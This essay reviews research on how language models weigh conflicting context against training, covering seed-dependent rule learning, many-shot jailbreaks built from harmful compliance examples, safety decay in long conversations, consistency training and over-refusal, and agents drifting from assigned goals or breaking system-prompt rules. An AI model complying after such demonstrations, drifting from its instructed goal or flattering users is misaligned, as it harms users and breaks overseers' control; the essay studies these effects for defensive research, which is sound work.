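The differences would matter to someone who repeats a correction for emphasis, because a model that relies on rarity would assign the corrected value a lower probability with each repetition.

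Longer training did not reliably narrow the differences in score between runs. In the three settings with the widest gaps, the range of scores stayed about the same or grew from the first half of steps 8,000 to 16,000 to the second. One run's score rose from 34 at step 10,000 to 86 at step 12,000, with perfect accuracy at both steps and no sign of the change in the training loss. Doubling the planned length of training raised another run's score from 35 to 91.

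Liao and Liang explain this by noting that both rules always give the same answer in training. The training loss therefore can't favor either one, and which rule a network ends up closer to depends on its seed and training schedule. The researchers tried to confirm this by measuring the shape of the loss around the trained weights, but the test was uninformative, so their explanation rests on the design of the language and the variation between runs.

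### What the data did determine

The seeds differed much less in when a network learned to look up the right fact. The table gives the average number of training steps this took, estimated from the training loss, as a range over the three seeds. The last column gives the average rarity score over all the runs in each row.

| Copies of the old value | Steps until lookup appears | Average rarity score |
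|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,220–6,100 | 47.9 |
| 5 | 1,740–2,660 | 76.8 |
| 8 | 740–1,180 | 85.8 |
| 12 | 400–420 | 96.2 |
| 16 | 375–400 | 87.9 |

Lookup came earlier with more repetition, and the ranges don't overlap until 12 copies. The average rarity score also rose through 12 copies, so the data influenced how the networks responded to rarity, though it didn't determine how an individual run would respond. Repetition may not directly cause either trend, because documents with 16 copies of the old value also mention only about nine different facts, compared with about 28 in documents with three copies.

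Before they learned lookup, many networks copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document, whatever the question was. Every statement has four tokens, so the answer's distance from the end depends only on how many statements follow the update. If that number is equally likely to be one, two or three, this shortcut gives the right answer a third of the time. Two extra runs with only two copies of the old value were still at 32.5 percent accuracy when training ended.

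Testing a network before lookup appears can give a misleading result. In 32 of the 75 runs, the last test before that point gave a rarity score below 20, which would normally suggest a preference for repeated values. But those networks couldn't yet find the fact, so they had no rule for choosing between its values. Some earlier research on small models may have the same problem, since a model can have a consistent bias without a method for the task.

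Training data has a clearer effect when some of the alternatives fit it better than others. Gibson and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. Whether a network memorized those processes or learned a method that also worked on new ones depended on how many the set contained.

### Prompt against weights

The amount of training can also reverse the outcome of a conflict. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labeled characters, then a third to label, which was always another drawing of one of the first two. Each of the 12,800 character classes kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the matching example or use what it had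 learned about that character.

The flip test swaps two labels in the prompt. If character X had label 24 in training and Y had 25, the prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and the network has to give the label for X. It answers 25 if it follows the prompt and 24 if it follows its training. Early in training, the network mostly followed the prompt. After much more training, it gave the label it had learned almost every time.

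The network still needed the prompt, because it worked by finding the learned label among the labels shown there and copying it, regardless of which character it was next to. If that label was missing, the network did little better than chance. This resembles Min and colleagues' account of random labels.

The two strategies also shared parts. The second layer copied a label to the output in both cases, and the network switched strategies because the first layer changed what it passed to the second. When Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that only the prompt-based strategy could solve, it made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly once they gave it the trained second layer of a network that had ended up relying on learned labels. One strategy can therefore help another form and later replace it.

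Singh and colleagues reasoned that following the prompt was slightly harder because the two drawings of a character differed. When they used the same drawing in the example and the question, the network kept following the prompt. The change also worked in a 12-layer transformer, where prompt-following had otherwise declined much more slowly and the decline was still incomplete when training ended. So a small difference in the data can determine which strategy lasts, provided it makes one fit better than the other.

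### Copying the pattern or doing the task

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar changes in full-sized language models. It tests checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved during training) from the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, whose developers have released the checkpoints and the training data.

In one test, 32 arithmetic demonstrations have the correct answers 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32. The final question is 68 − 62, so continuing the sequence gives 33 and doing the arithmetic gives 6. In another test, four equations all have the answer 83, but the correct answer to the fifth is 16. Other versions use letter counting, short programs and logic puzzles. The demonstrations contain no errors or contradictions. They fit both the surface pattern and the real task, much as Liao and Liang's documents fit two rules.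 The pattern and the task give different answers only on the final question.

Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the right answer and the answer that continues the pattern, so a score of zero means the model always favored the pattern. The smaller model tended to continue the pattern. Its score on letter counting, where four demonstrations shared the same answer, stayed near zero throughout pretraining. The larger model did the task more often, but its score could change abruptly. On the arithmetic sequence, it scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, zero after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion.

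Both models also switched back and forth on flipped labels during training, so the result of a flipped-label test can depend on when training stopped. Wen and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with 24 to 100 demonstrations. On IMDB film reviews, the smaller model consistently kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels, while the larger one often followed the flip, which agrees with what Wei and colleagues found about size in 2023. The larger model's advantage may partly reflect the greater computation spent on training it, because the advantage disappeared when Wen and colleagues compared the models at equal training computation.

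Noise in the tests is unlikely to explain the swings. The same models were stable on ten ordinary datasets, and one more training step from a checkpoint barely changed the probabilities. Averaging the weights of five neighboring checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Two other models, Apertus 8B and 70B, showed similar swings.

Wen and colleagues describe the models as hopping between "parrot-like" and "intelligence-like" computation. I think this overstates how general the changes are. Across checkpoints, the flipped-label scores on two sets of film reviews correlated at only 0.43, and scores on sentiment and topic tasks were almost unrelated. A checkpoint that copies the pattern in one task may well solve another. These two terms also obscure a difference between the tests. A model succeeds on the flipped-label test by following the demonstrations, but it fails the arithmetic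 test if it follows their most obvious pattern.

Their best evidence that data matters comes from continuing to train a checkpoint of the larger model. They used text that had come just before the model shifted toward either copying or doing the task in the original run. The score on the arithmetic sequence settled in the intended direction with this text, but kept swinging with randomly chosen text. This was a preliminary experiment on one task, and it doesn't show which features of the text were responsible.

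The state of the model before post-training may also affect the finished model. Wen and colleagues gave the same post-training to two checkpoints, one that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly. After training on mathematics, the better one scored 36.3 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the other scored 29.8 percent. But a gap of this size could come from the random seed alone. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed only in their seed, and two scored about 76 while the third scored 68.7. That difference was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study.

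### Recognizing a task and learning one

A model can use demonstrations to recognize a task it learned in pretraining or to learn a new one. In *Investigating the Pre-training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the two abilities separately at 16 points in each model's pretraining. They tested recognition by giving the demonstrations random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols. They used 16 demonstrations, 16 datasets, and models with 410 million to 65 billion parameters.

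Wang and colleagues report that the abilities compete. They count a case of competition when one score rises and the other falls between neighboring checkpoints, each by more than one point. In some models, this happened over half the time. But two unrelated scores that fluctuated this much would also move in opposite directions about half the time, so the frequency alone is weak evidence of competition.

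They also measured competition between the two abilities as how much one fell relative to the other's gain. Models with more competition had lower final accuracy with ordinary demonstrations, with a correlation of −0.714. The comparison covers only ten models, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about −0.93 to −0.15. Six of the ten are Pythia models of different sizes, and the larger ones generally had both less competition and better accuracy, so size could account for much of the relationship.

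Wang and colleagues combined the Pythia-1B checkpoint that was best at recognition with the one that was best at learning, averaging their predictions with weights based on their scores. The combination reached 56.3 percent accuracy, compared with 44.6 percent for the ordinary Pythia-1B and 52.8 percent for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. The two abilities can therefore peak at different points in training, and the final checkpoint need not have both at their best. Wang and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues, suggest that the abilities compete for limited capacity in the network, but neither study observed this directly.

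### What a test score can certify

An ordinary test can show that a model does well on questions like those in the test. But if two rules give the same answer to every question, the score doesn't show which rule the model uses, no matter how many questions there are. Finding out requires prompts where the rules give different answers.

The number of models to test depends on the claim. Testing a single released model is enough to learn how that model handles a conflict, since its weights are fixed. The result may not hold for a retrained version, even one trained on the same data and with the same scores. Showing that certain data or a certain training method produces the behavior requires several training runs, and Liao and Liang's results suggest that it also requires tests at several checkpoints.

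Ordinary performance appears to vary less across seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs, with nine new seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and found that training was highly consistent apart from some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that models with different seeds grow apart during training and then slowly converge. Larger models converge faster, and smaller ones never fully converge. But models that perform similarly on ordinary text can still respond differently to conflicts, as Liao and Liang's runs did even though they all had nearly perfect accuracy.

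None of these studies trained a large language model several times and compared how the copies handled conflicting prompts. Roughly half the settings in the artificial language depended on the seed, but we can't assume the same proportion of conflicts would in a large model. Real text includes some documents in which the newest value isn't the rarest, such as a news report that gives an early casualty figure once and the corrected figure five times. Training on such documents favors the newest value, though nobody knows how many are needed for a model to learn that preference. Post-training can add more examples that distinguish the rules, as symbol tuning did.

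The argument about rules that always agree in training also applies to large models, because it doesn't depend on model size. Suppose that in every safety-training conversation, the assistant's earlier replies already follow the developer's policy. The rules "refuse dangerous requests" and "behave as in the earlier turns" would then lead to the same next reply, so good scores on similar conversations wouldn't show which one the model had learned.

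## Does safety training hold when a conversation shows mixed conduct?

When the assistant's earlier replies break the developer's policy, it can't both refuse a dangerous request and behave as it did in those turns. In 2024, Anil and colleagues showed that long runs of examples of unsafe conduct can weaken a model's refusals. Their result doesn't establish whether such examples make the model more likely to answer dangerous requests in particular or requests of any kind.

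The difference matters for ordinary use because most conversations consist of helpful replies to harmless requests. If every helpful reply made a model slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests, a long conversation about cooking would make the model less safe.

### Does any helpful reply count?

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) put two kinds of examples in the same conversation. An ordinary example shows the assistant helping with a harmless request, and a harmful example shows it helping with a request it should have refused.

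The study compared three hypotheses. Under the total-count hypothesis, every helpful reply has the same effect, so only the number of examples matters. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only harmful examples matter, because the model already answers harmless requests and another such answer adds no new evidence. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both kinds matter but by different amounts, and harmless examples could either raise or lower compliance with harmful requests.

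The experiment used the finished, safety-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each conversation ended with one of 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, and each request appeared with two random sets of examples. A classifier identified refusals, and every other reply counted as compliance, even if it was vague or useless, so the compliance rates probably overstate how often the models gave real help.

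To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel fixed the total number of examples, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the share that were harmful. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, whereas the hypothesis predicted no change. These three models also distinguished harmful examples from ordinary ones, with similar results whether the ordinary ones were general chat, safe questions that sound dangerous or harmless rewrites of the harmful requests.

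GPT-OSS kept refusing most requests regardless of the examples. Dai and Patel reject the total-count hypothesis for this model too, but the evidence is weak. When the ordinary examples were the harmless rewrites, its compliance did not depend significantly on the harmful share at any length. GPT-OSS barely responded to either kind of example, so there is little basis for saying that it distinguishes them.

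### Ordinary examples can strengthen refusals

To find out whether ordinary examples matter at all, Dai and Patel held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added ordinary ones. They then fitted a regression,

log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(*H* + 1) + β₂ log(*B* + 1),

where *H* is the number of harmful examples and *B* the number of ordinary ones. Like the Bayesian formula for personas, it adds up contributions in log odds. If β₂ is zero, only harmful examples count. If it is negative, ordinary examples make compliance with the final harmful request less likely.

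| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Odds of compliance after 32 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

Thirty-two ordinary examples multiply Gemma's odds of complying by 33^−0.201, or about 0.5. With these examples, a model that would otherwise comply half the time complies about a third of the time. The first few examples have the largest effect because the formula uses logarithms, and three are enough to cut the odds by about a quarter.

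The positive coefficient for GPT-OSS is statistically significant but very small. Adding 32 ordinary examples would raise compliance from 10.3 percent to about 11.4 percent. Dai and Patel suggest that the model's safety training covered long runs of harmful examples but perhaps not mixtures of harmful and ordinary ones. Ordinary helpfulness therefore does little to weaken refusals in any of these four models, and it strengthens them in two.

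Dai and Patel think that ordinary examples prompt Llama and Gemma to act like the "helpful and harmless" assistant they were trained to be. With 64 examples, a quarter of them harmful, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with none, so something in those conversations must have favored refusal. If the ordinary examples had only drawn attention away from the harmful ones, Llama's compliance could not have fallen below its rate with no examples.

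Length could be part of the reason. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that refusal rates rose for some models and fell for others when AI agents' prompts contained up to 200,000 tokens of padding. Dai and Patel did not compare ordinary examples with neutral text of the same length, so they can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of length.

In at least one model, Gemma, ordinary examples also don't offset the harmful ones. In the same tests with 64 examples, its compliance was 34 to 42 points above its starting rate, even when three quarters of the examples were ordinary.

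### What changed between training stages

Dai and Patel repeated the experiment on copies of OLMo from three successive stages of post-training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference optimization uses pairs of replies to the same request and makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

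After supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient for ordinary examples, β₂, was +0.092, so 32 of them raised the odds of harmful compliance by about 38 percent. It was −0.011 after preference optimization and −0.012 in the finished model. Neither later value differs significantly from zero, and their p-values imply 95 percent confidence intervals of about −0.026 to +0.003, far below +0.092, so the effect disappeared rather than going undetected. Harmful examples still raised compliance in the finished model, though the last stage lowered compliance overall.

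This suggests that supervised fine-tuning left refusals tied to a general tendency to cooperate, and that a later stage separated them. One possible reason is that helpful replies usually follow other helpful replies in fine-tuning data, so a model can fit most of the data by continuing to help. A preference pair can compare a refusal with a compliant answer to the same dangerous request. Both replies follow the same earlier conversation, so the model has to learn from the content of the request. Nobody has tested this explanation on OLMo.

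The abstract calls preference optimization the "critical" stage, but the paper's summary of the result says only that it coincides with the change. The more cautious wording is better because the stages used different data as well as different methods, and preference optimization came second, so further training of another kind might have had the same effect. Each stage was also run only once, and Liao and Liang's networks showed how much a random seed can change the rule a model follows.

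Results from the other model families are also inconclusive. All three finished models had received safety training, yet ordinary examples lowered compliance in two and slightly raised it in the third. A better test would start several runs from the same fine-tuned model, training some on preference pairs and giving the others more supervised training on only the preferred replies.

### Refusing in the demonstrated format

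A model can copy the format of the examples without copying their conduct. Dai and Patel began every example reply with a fixed phrase, either the neutral "Answer:" or a cheerful offer of help. They then checked whether the model's reply to the final harmful request began with the same phrase.

With equal numbers of ordinary and harmful examples, Llama used the neutral phrase in 86.9 percent of its refusals and the cheerful one in 51.5 percent, so it sometimes opened with an offer of help and then refused. Gemma used the cheerful phrase in 52.1 percent of its compliant replies but in 0.1 percent of its refusals. OLMo fell between these two, and GPT-OSS mostly gave a standard refusal without the phrase.

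Llama also copied the neutral phrase at least 86 percent of the time in the test where its compliance fell below the starting rate. Copying a format is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will copy unsafe conduct.

Dai and Patel conclude that refusal in Gemma overrides everything the model picked up from the examples. The data also fit a narrower explanation, in which Gemma may have learned to open refusals with particular words that replace any other opening phrase. Testing a format that doesn't conflict with those words, such as a closing line or a different language, would show whether Gemma drops the demonstrated format altogether or only at the start of a reply.

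### Conversations that have already gone wrong

Mixed conduct can arise without an attacker. A new model may take over a conversation that an older one handled badly, or a user in distress may receive several good replies and then a poor one. Anthropic tested its 4.5 generation of Claude models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. In the hardest test, the models had to continue real conversations in which older Claude models had sometimes responded inappropriately. The table shows the percentage of appropriate responses.

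| Model | Single message with clear risk | Several turns | Continuing an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |

The models' single-message scores are nearly the same, but their scores for continuing a conversation range from 36 to 91 percent. The three tests used different material, so the gaps between columns don't measure the effect of the earlier turns alone. Still, a developer who looked only at the first column would have missed most of the difference between Opus 4.1 and its successor.

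The same models did much worse on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When they continued older conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course 10 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 37 percent. These figures aren't comparable with those for self-harm, because Anthropic had not selected the conversations for bad replies. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasized pushback, which some users may find excessive. It had reduced pushback in Opus 4.5 in favor of warmth, which partly explains that model's low score.

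OpenAI reports a similar weakness in ChatGPT. According to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that violates the safeguards many messages later. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later updates meant to help ChatGPT recognize risk that emerges gradually.

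Models' responses can become much less safe over a conversation with a persistently adversarial user. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all responses were safe at the start, but only about 45 percent were safe by the eleventh level of the conversation. The decline continued even as more of the simulated user's messages became safe, which suggests that earlier requests and concessions still influenced the replies. The researchers caution that accumulated context may not be the only cause.

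Anthropic's reports on newer models show little change in multi-turn conversations. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8, and that safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. Claude Mythos 5.1 also did about as well as its predecessor over several turns, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often. Single-message and multi-turn results can therefore change independently between versions.

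### Training for consistent conduct

Developers can train for stability directly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as any procedure that encourages similar outputs or internal activations across related inputs, without labeled answers. In simplified form, the training minimizes the average of

*d*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two versions of a prompt, *f* is the model's output or activations, and *d* measures how different the two results are. Nothing in this expression specifies which output is right. A model that answered every dangerous request in both versions would get a perfect score of zero.

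To avoid this problem, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used only requests that the model already refused when asked plainly (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*). They trained the model to give the same refusals when manipulative text surrounded the request. In a second version, they trained the model's activations on the manipulative prompt to match its activations on the plain request. The table shows the results, in percent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking mode off.

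| Test | Before training | Trained on activations | Trained on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests (ClearHarm) | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |
| Complied with harmful requests (WildguardTest) | 47.2 | 24.0 | 8.4 |
| Answered harmless requests (XSTest) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 77.9 |
| Answered harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

Training on replies nearly eliminated compliance on ClearHarm, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in the last test. Those requests were written to resemble dangerous ones, so the model would refuse a smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary use. Some other training settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals, but they did not test this.

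Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that training on replies collected in advance makes models memorize their surface form. In their method, the model writes new replies to the altered prompt throughout training. A frozen copy of the original model sees the clean prompt and scores each token of those replies. The training signal is

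log *p*(token | altered prompt, current model) − log *p*(token | clean prompt, original model).

Suppose a user suggests the wrong answer "C" to a multiple-choice question. If the current model gives "C" a probability of 60 percent and the frozen copy, prompted without the suggestion, gives it 10 percent, the difference in log probability is log 6, or about 1.8. Training then makes "C" less likely.

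Across three models, the new method lowered the rate of adopting a user's wrong answer from 15.4 to 8.1 percent, compared with 11.2 percent for training on replies collected in advance. After sycophancy training on GPT-OSS-20B, the older method lowered scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while the new one kept them within about 7 points of the original model's. The new method needs more computation because the model has to write replies at every step and the frozen copy has to score them. Han and colleagues did not measure its effect on long-context reasoning or conversation quality.

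*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends consistency training to other parts of the network, with versions that match attention weights or activations inside the MLP blocks.

All these methods require someone to decide what the model should ignore. This is fairly easy when the text is a user's wrong suggestion or an attempt to get around a refusal, but harder in a long conversation, where the turn that shows bad conduct may also contain a fact the model needs later.

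### Costs in long conversations

Safety training on multi-turn conversations can make a model more resistant to attacks but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, compared two such training methods, MTSA and MUSE, on Llama-3.1-8B. The average success rate of several attacks that exploit the context fell from 76.7 percent to 33.3 percent with MTSA and 30.3 percent with MUSE. But on one test, MUSE raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 9 to 28 percent. Both methods also lowered scores on general and long-context benchmarks by up to four points.

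Chen and colleagues' method leaves the weights unchanged and adds one fixed example of a refusal to the prompt. At the end of the prompt, this example reduced the average attack success rate to 2.8 percent and barely affected harmless requests. It was much less effective earlier in the prompt. On one benchmark, the success rate was 63.5 percent without the example, 58.0 percent with it at the start, 42.5 percent in the middle and 4.2 percent at the end. This fits the recency effects in other experiments with examples. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper gives two different rates, 22.0 and 39.5 percent, for the unprotected Qwen2.5-7B under what seems to be the same condition.

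The most relevant study of how such training affects useful in-context learning is Ackerman and Panickssery's *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some showed the assistant returning to proper conduct after a series of bad replies, and others were normal conversations or number-sequence tasks.

On the longest prompts tested, the training raised the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate. The share rose from 4 to 100 percent when the earlier replies insulted the user, and from 56–79 percent to 96–99 percent on three sets of harmful requests.

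Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning made the bad reply less likely at the start, but additional bad examples still raised its likelihood at the same rate. A model trained this way would only need more examples before it produced the bad reply. Ackerman and Panickssery also reduced the rate, and on three of their four datasets additional examples no longer made the bad reply more likely. Their prompts had at most 8,192 tokens, so the result may not hold in context windows a hundred times longer.

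The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than before, unlike the models trained with MUSE. To test in-context learning, Ackerman and Panickssery gave it up to 64 examples that paired strings of zeros and ones with the words "even" and "odd", without explaining the task, and it did as well as the original model. The main drawback was its style. In long, harmless conversations, judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one, apparently because the fine-tuned model's replies had fewer explanations and lists.

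The number task is a narrow test of what users might lose, especially since the training data included similar sequences. Someone who supplies ten blunt product reviews and wants an eleventh needs the model to pick up the tone of the examples, which is closer to what the training suppressed. A model that has learned to disregard rude replies might also soften the eleventh review, but Ackerman and Panickssery did not test for that.

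## Do long working histories shift a model's beliefs and goals?

Ordinary work can also fill a context window with material that conflicts with a model's instructions or training, such as a user's arguments or the model's own mistakes. If the model's answers then change, the cause could be the material's content or just its length, so experiments need to control for length here too.

### Opinions after arguing and reading

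Geng and colleagues looked for shifts after four kinds of work. In debate, two models argued opposite sides. In persuasion, one model tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds. The questions for both came from 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In the reading test, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing and then answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control. In the research test, the model searched for political writing and summarized it.

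For actions, GPT-5-mini judged which position the model's choice reflected. The table shows how often the models' positions changed, in percent.

| Model | Debate, answers | Debate, actions | Reading, answers | Reading, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
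| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |

When the other model argued with facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent of its answers. This result doesn't show that argument moves models more than reading does, because the two tests used different questions. For the safety questions, the researchers picked requests that one model accepted and the other refused, so many were probably borderline. A shift can also make a model more cautious. Claude often refused these requests, which made it more likely to persuade its partner that they might be harmful.

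Reading political texts moved the models' answers toward the texts' side, so length alone can't explain the effect. With conservative texts, the shift generally grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive texts, the shift came early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive.

To find out which parts of a text mattered, Geng and colleagues hid the 200 sentences most closely related to each survey question. On three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its answers whether it read the full texts, the texts without those sentences, or only those sentences. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's general framing matters more than specific information, but Grok 4's results don't show this, because either part of the text was enough to produce the same rate of change.

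The paper's data fit its results section, which describes words and actions as partly misaligned, better than its abstract, which presents them as moving together. After doing research, GPT-5 changed 1.7 percent of its answers but 9.9 percent of its actions. During persuasion, answers changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Even equal rates wouldn't prove that the two move together, because a model could change its answers on some questions and its actions on others.

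### Leftovers from an earlier task

A history can also affect answers when it contains no argument. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave four models six turns of one task, with correct answers, and then a question from a different task. After six news summaries, GPT-4's accuracy on algebra questions was 7.6 percent lower than with no history, and Mistral-7B's was 22.6 percent lower. But after six film reviews, Mistral-7B did 12.2 percent better at algebra than with no history. When the final task was to classify a film review, switching from another task changed accuracy by less than 3 percent in all but one case.

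Nothing in these prompts told the models to continue the earlier task, so only the pattern of the earlier turns conflicted with the new request. The comparison with an empty history can't separate the effect of switching tasks from the effect of a longer prompt. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026), which extends the work to models that also handle images, compares a switched history with one from the same task. Examples of the same task help the model, so a gap between the two may reflect the loss of that help as well as interference. The models that Gupta and colleagues tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the effect sizes they found are a poor guide to those in current models.

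### Copying earlier mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a better control for length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Each turn gave the model a word, and the model looked up the word's value in a list and added it to a running total. The researchers edited the model's earlier replies to contain a chosen share of errors, without changing their format. They scored each answer by whether the model had changed the previous total by the right amount, so an old mistake didn't automatically make a new answer wrong.

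When all the earlier answers in the history were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Since the number of turns was the same, the errors themselves must have caused the drop. Larger models were less affected by length but no less affected by errors.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Another possibility is that removing the reasoning from earlier turns reduced those turns' influence. Removing old turns also helped non-thinking models, while asking them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem.

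Longer runs also suggest that a full context window isn't the main cause of failure. In Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, and every model tested had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that these breakdowns showed no clear relation to how full the window was.

### Agents that drift from their goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built the trading simulation that Menon and colleagues later used. The system prompt gives the agent a goal, such as minimizing emissions, and messages from fictional stakeholders then push it toward another, such as profit. An agent that puts 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 percent under pressure has a drift score of 0.2.

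With a simple statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal and to ignore the other significantly reduced drift in all four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The stronger wording was less effective when the agent first had to pursue the opposite goal and then switch back, and agents drifted more the longer this first phase lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. In 240 such runs, it never drifted in what it bought, though it sometimes failed to sell unsuitable stocks it already held.

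To test the effect of length, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so length explains little of it. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of random replies. They regard this as suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern in their history. I think it is weak evidence about goals, because an agent that copies gibberish makes no trades, which is scored as maximum drift.

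In Menon and colleagues' tests, newer models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) showed almost no drift over 30 steps under the same pressure. But when models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, Qwen3 and the non-thinking version of Gemini generally drifted further. Claude with thinking usually identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. All the models inherited the same GPT-4o mini run, so the results may depend on its details.

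The new models inherited GPT-4o mini's stocks as well as its history. The drift score in this study depends on what the fund currently holds, so a model could make every new purchase correctly and still score badly because it hadn't sold the old stocks. In a version where the goal changed partway through, several models invested each new budget correctly but kept the unsuitable holdings. Failing to sell old stocks is a different error from copying bad decisions. Giving a model the same history with an empty portfolio would show how much of the drift comes from each.

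Most models recovered much better in a second setting, an emergency room where the agent sorts a queue of patients. There, an agent can presumably undo earlier choices by sorting the queue again. Menon and colleagues also suggest other reasons, such as the simpler task and the shorter runs. They instructed the agent to put insured patients first and measured drift toward treating the sickest first, so a low drift score isn't obviously a good result.

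A model's own history can also outweigh a new instruction. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to set the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently failed to switch, while Claude with thinking usually did. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. How strictly a model obeys its system prompt doesn't fully explain these results, because when the user openly contradicted the system prompt, Gemini usually followed the user, while Qwen3 was among the best at keeping to the system prompt.

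*History Anchors* (2026) reports that unsafe past actions in an agent's log can also steer frontier models toward unsafe choices, while harmless past actions don't. However, tests with inserted histories may not show how a model responds to its own past actions. The discussion in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) implies that a model that can distinguish the two might correct inserted misconduct but continue its own.

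### Drift toward trained values

Sometimes an agent breaks an instruction because the context appeals to a value it learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 12 tasks in a row. The system prompt set a rule, and comments in the code argued against it. In one test, the rule was to skip a security check for speed, and the comments argued for security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. When the rule favored security and the comments favored speed, it showed little drift.

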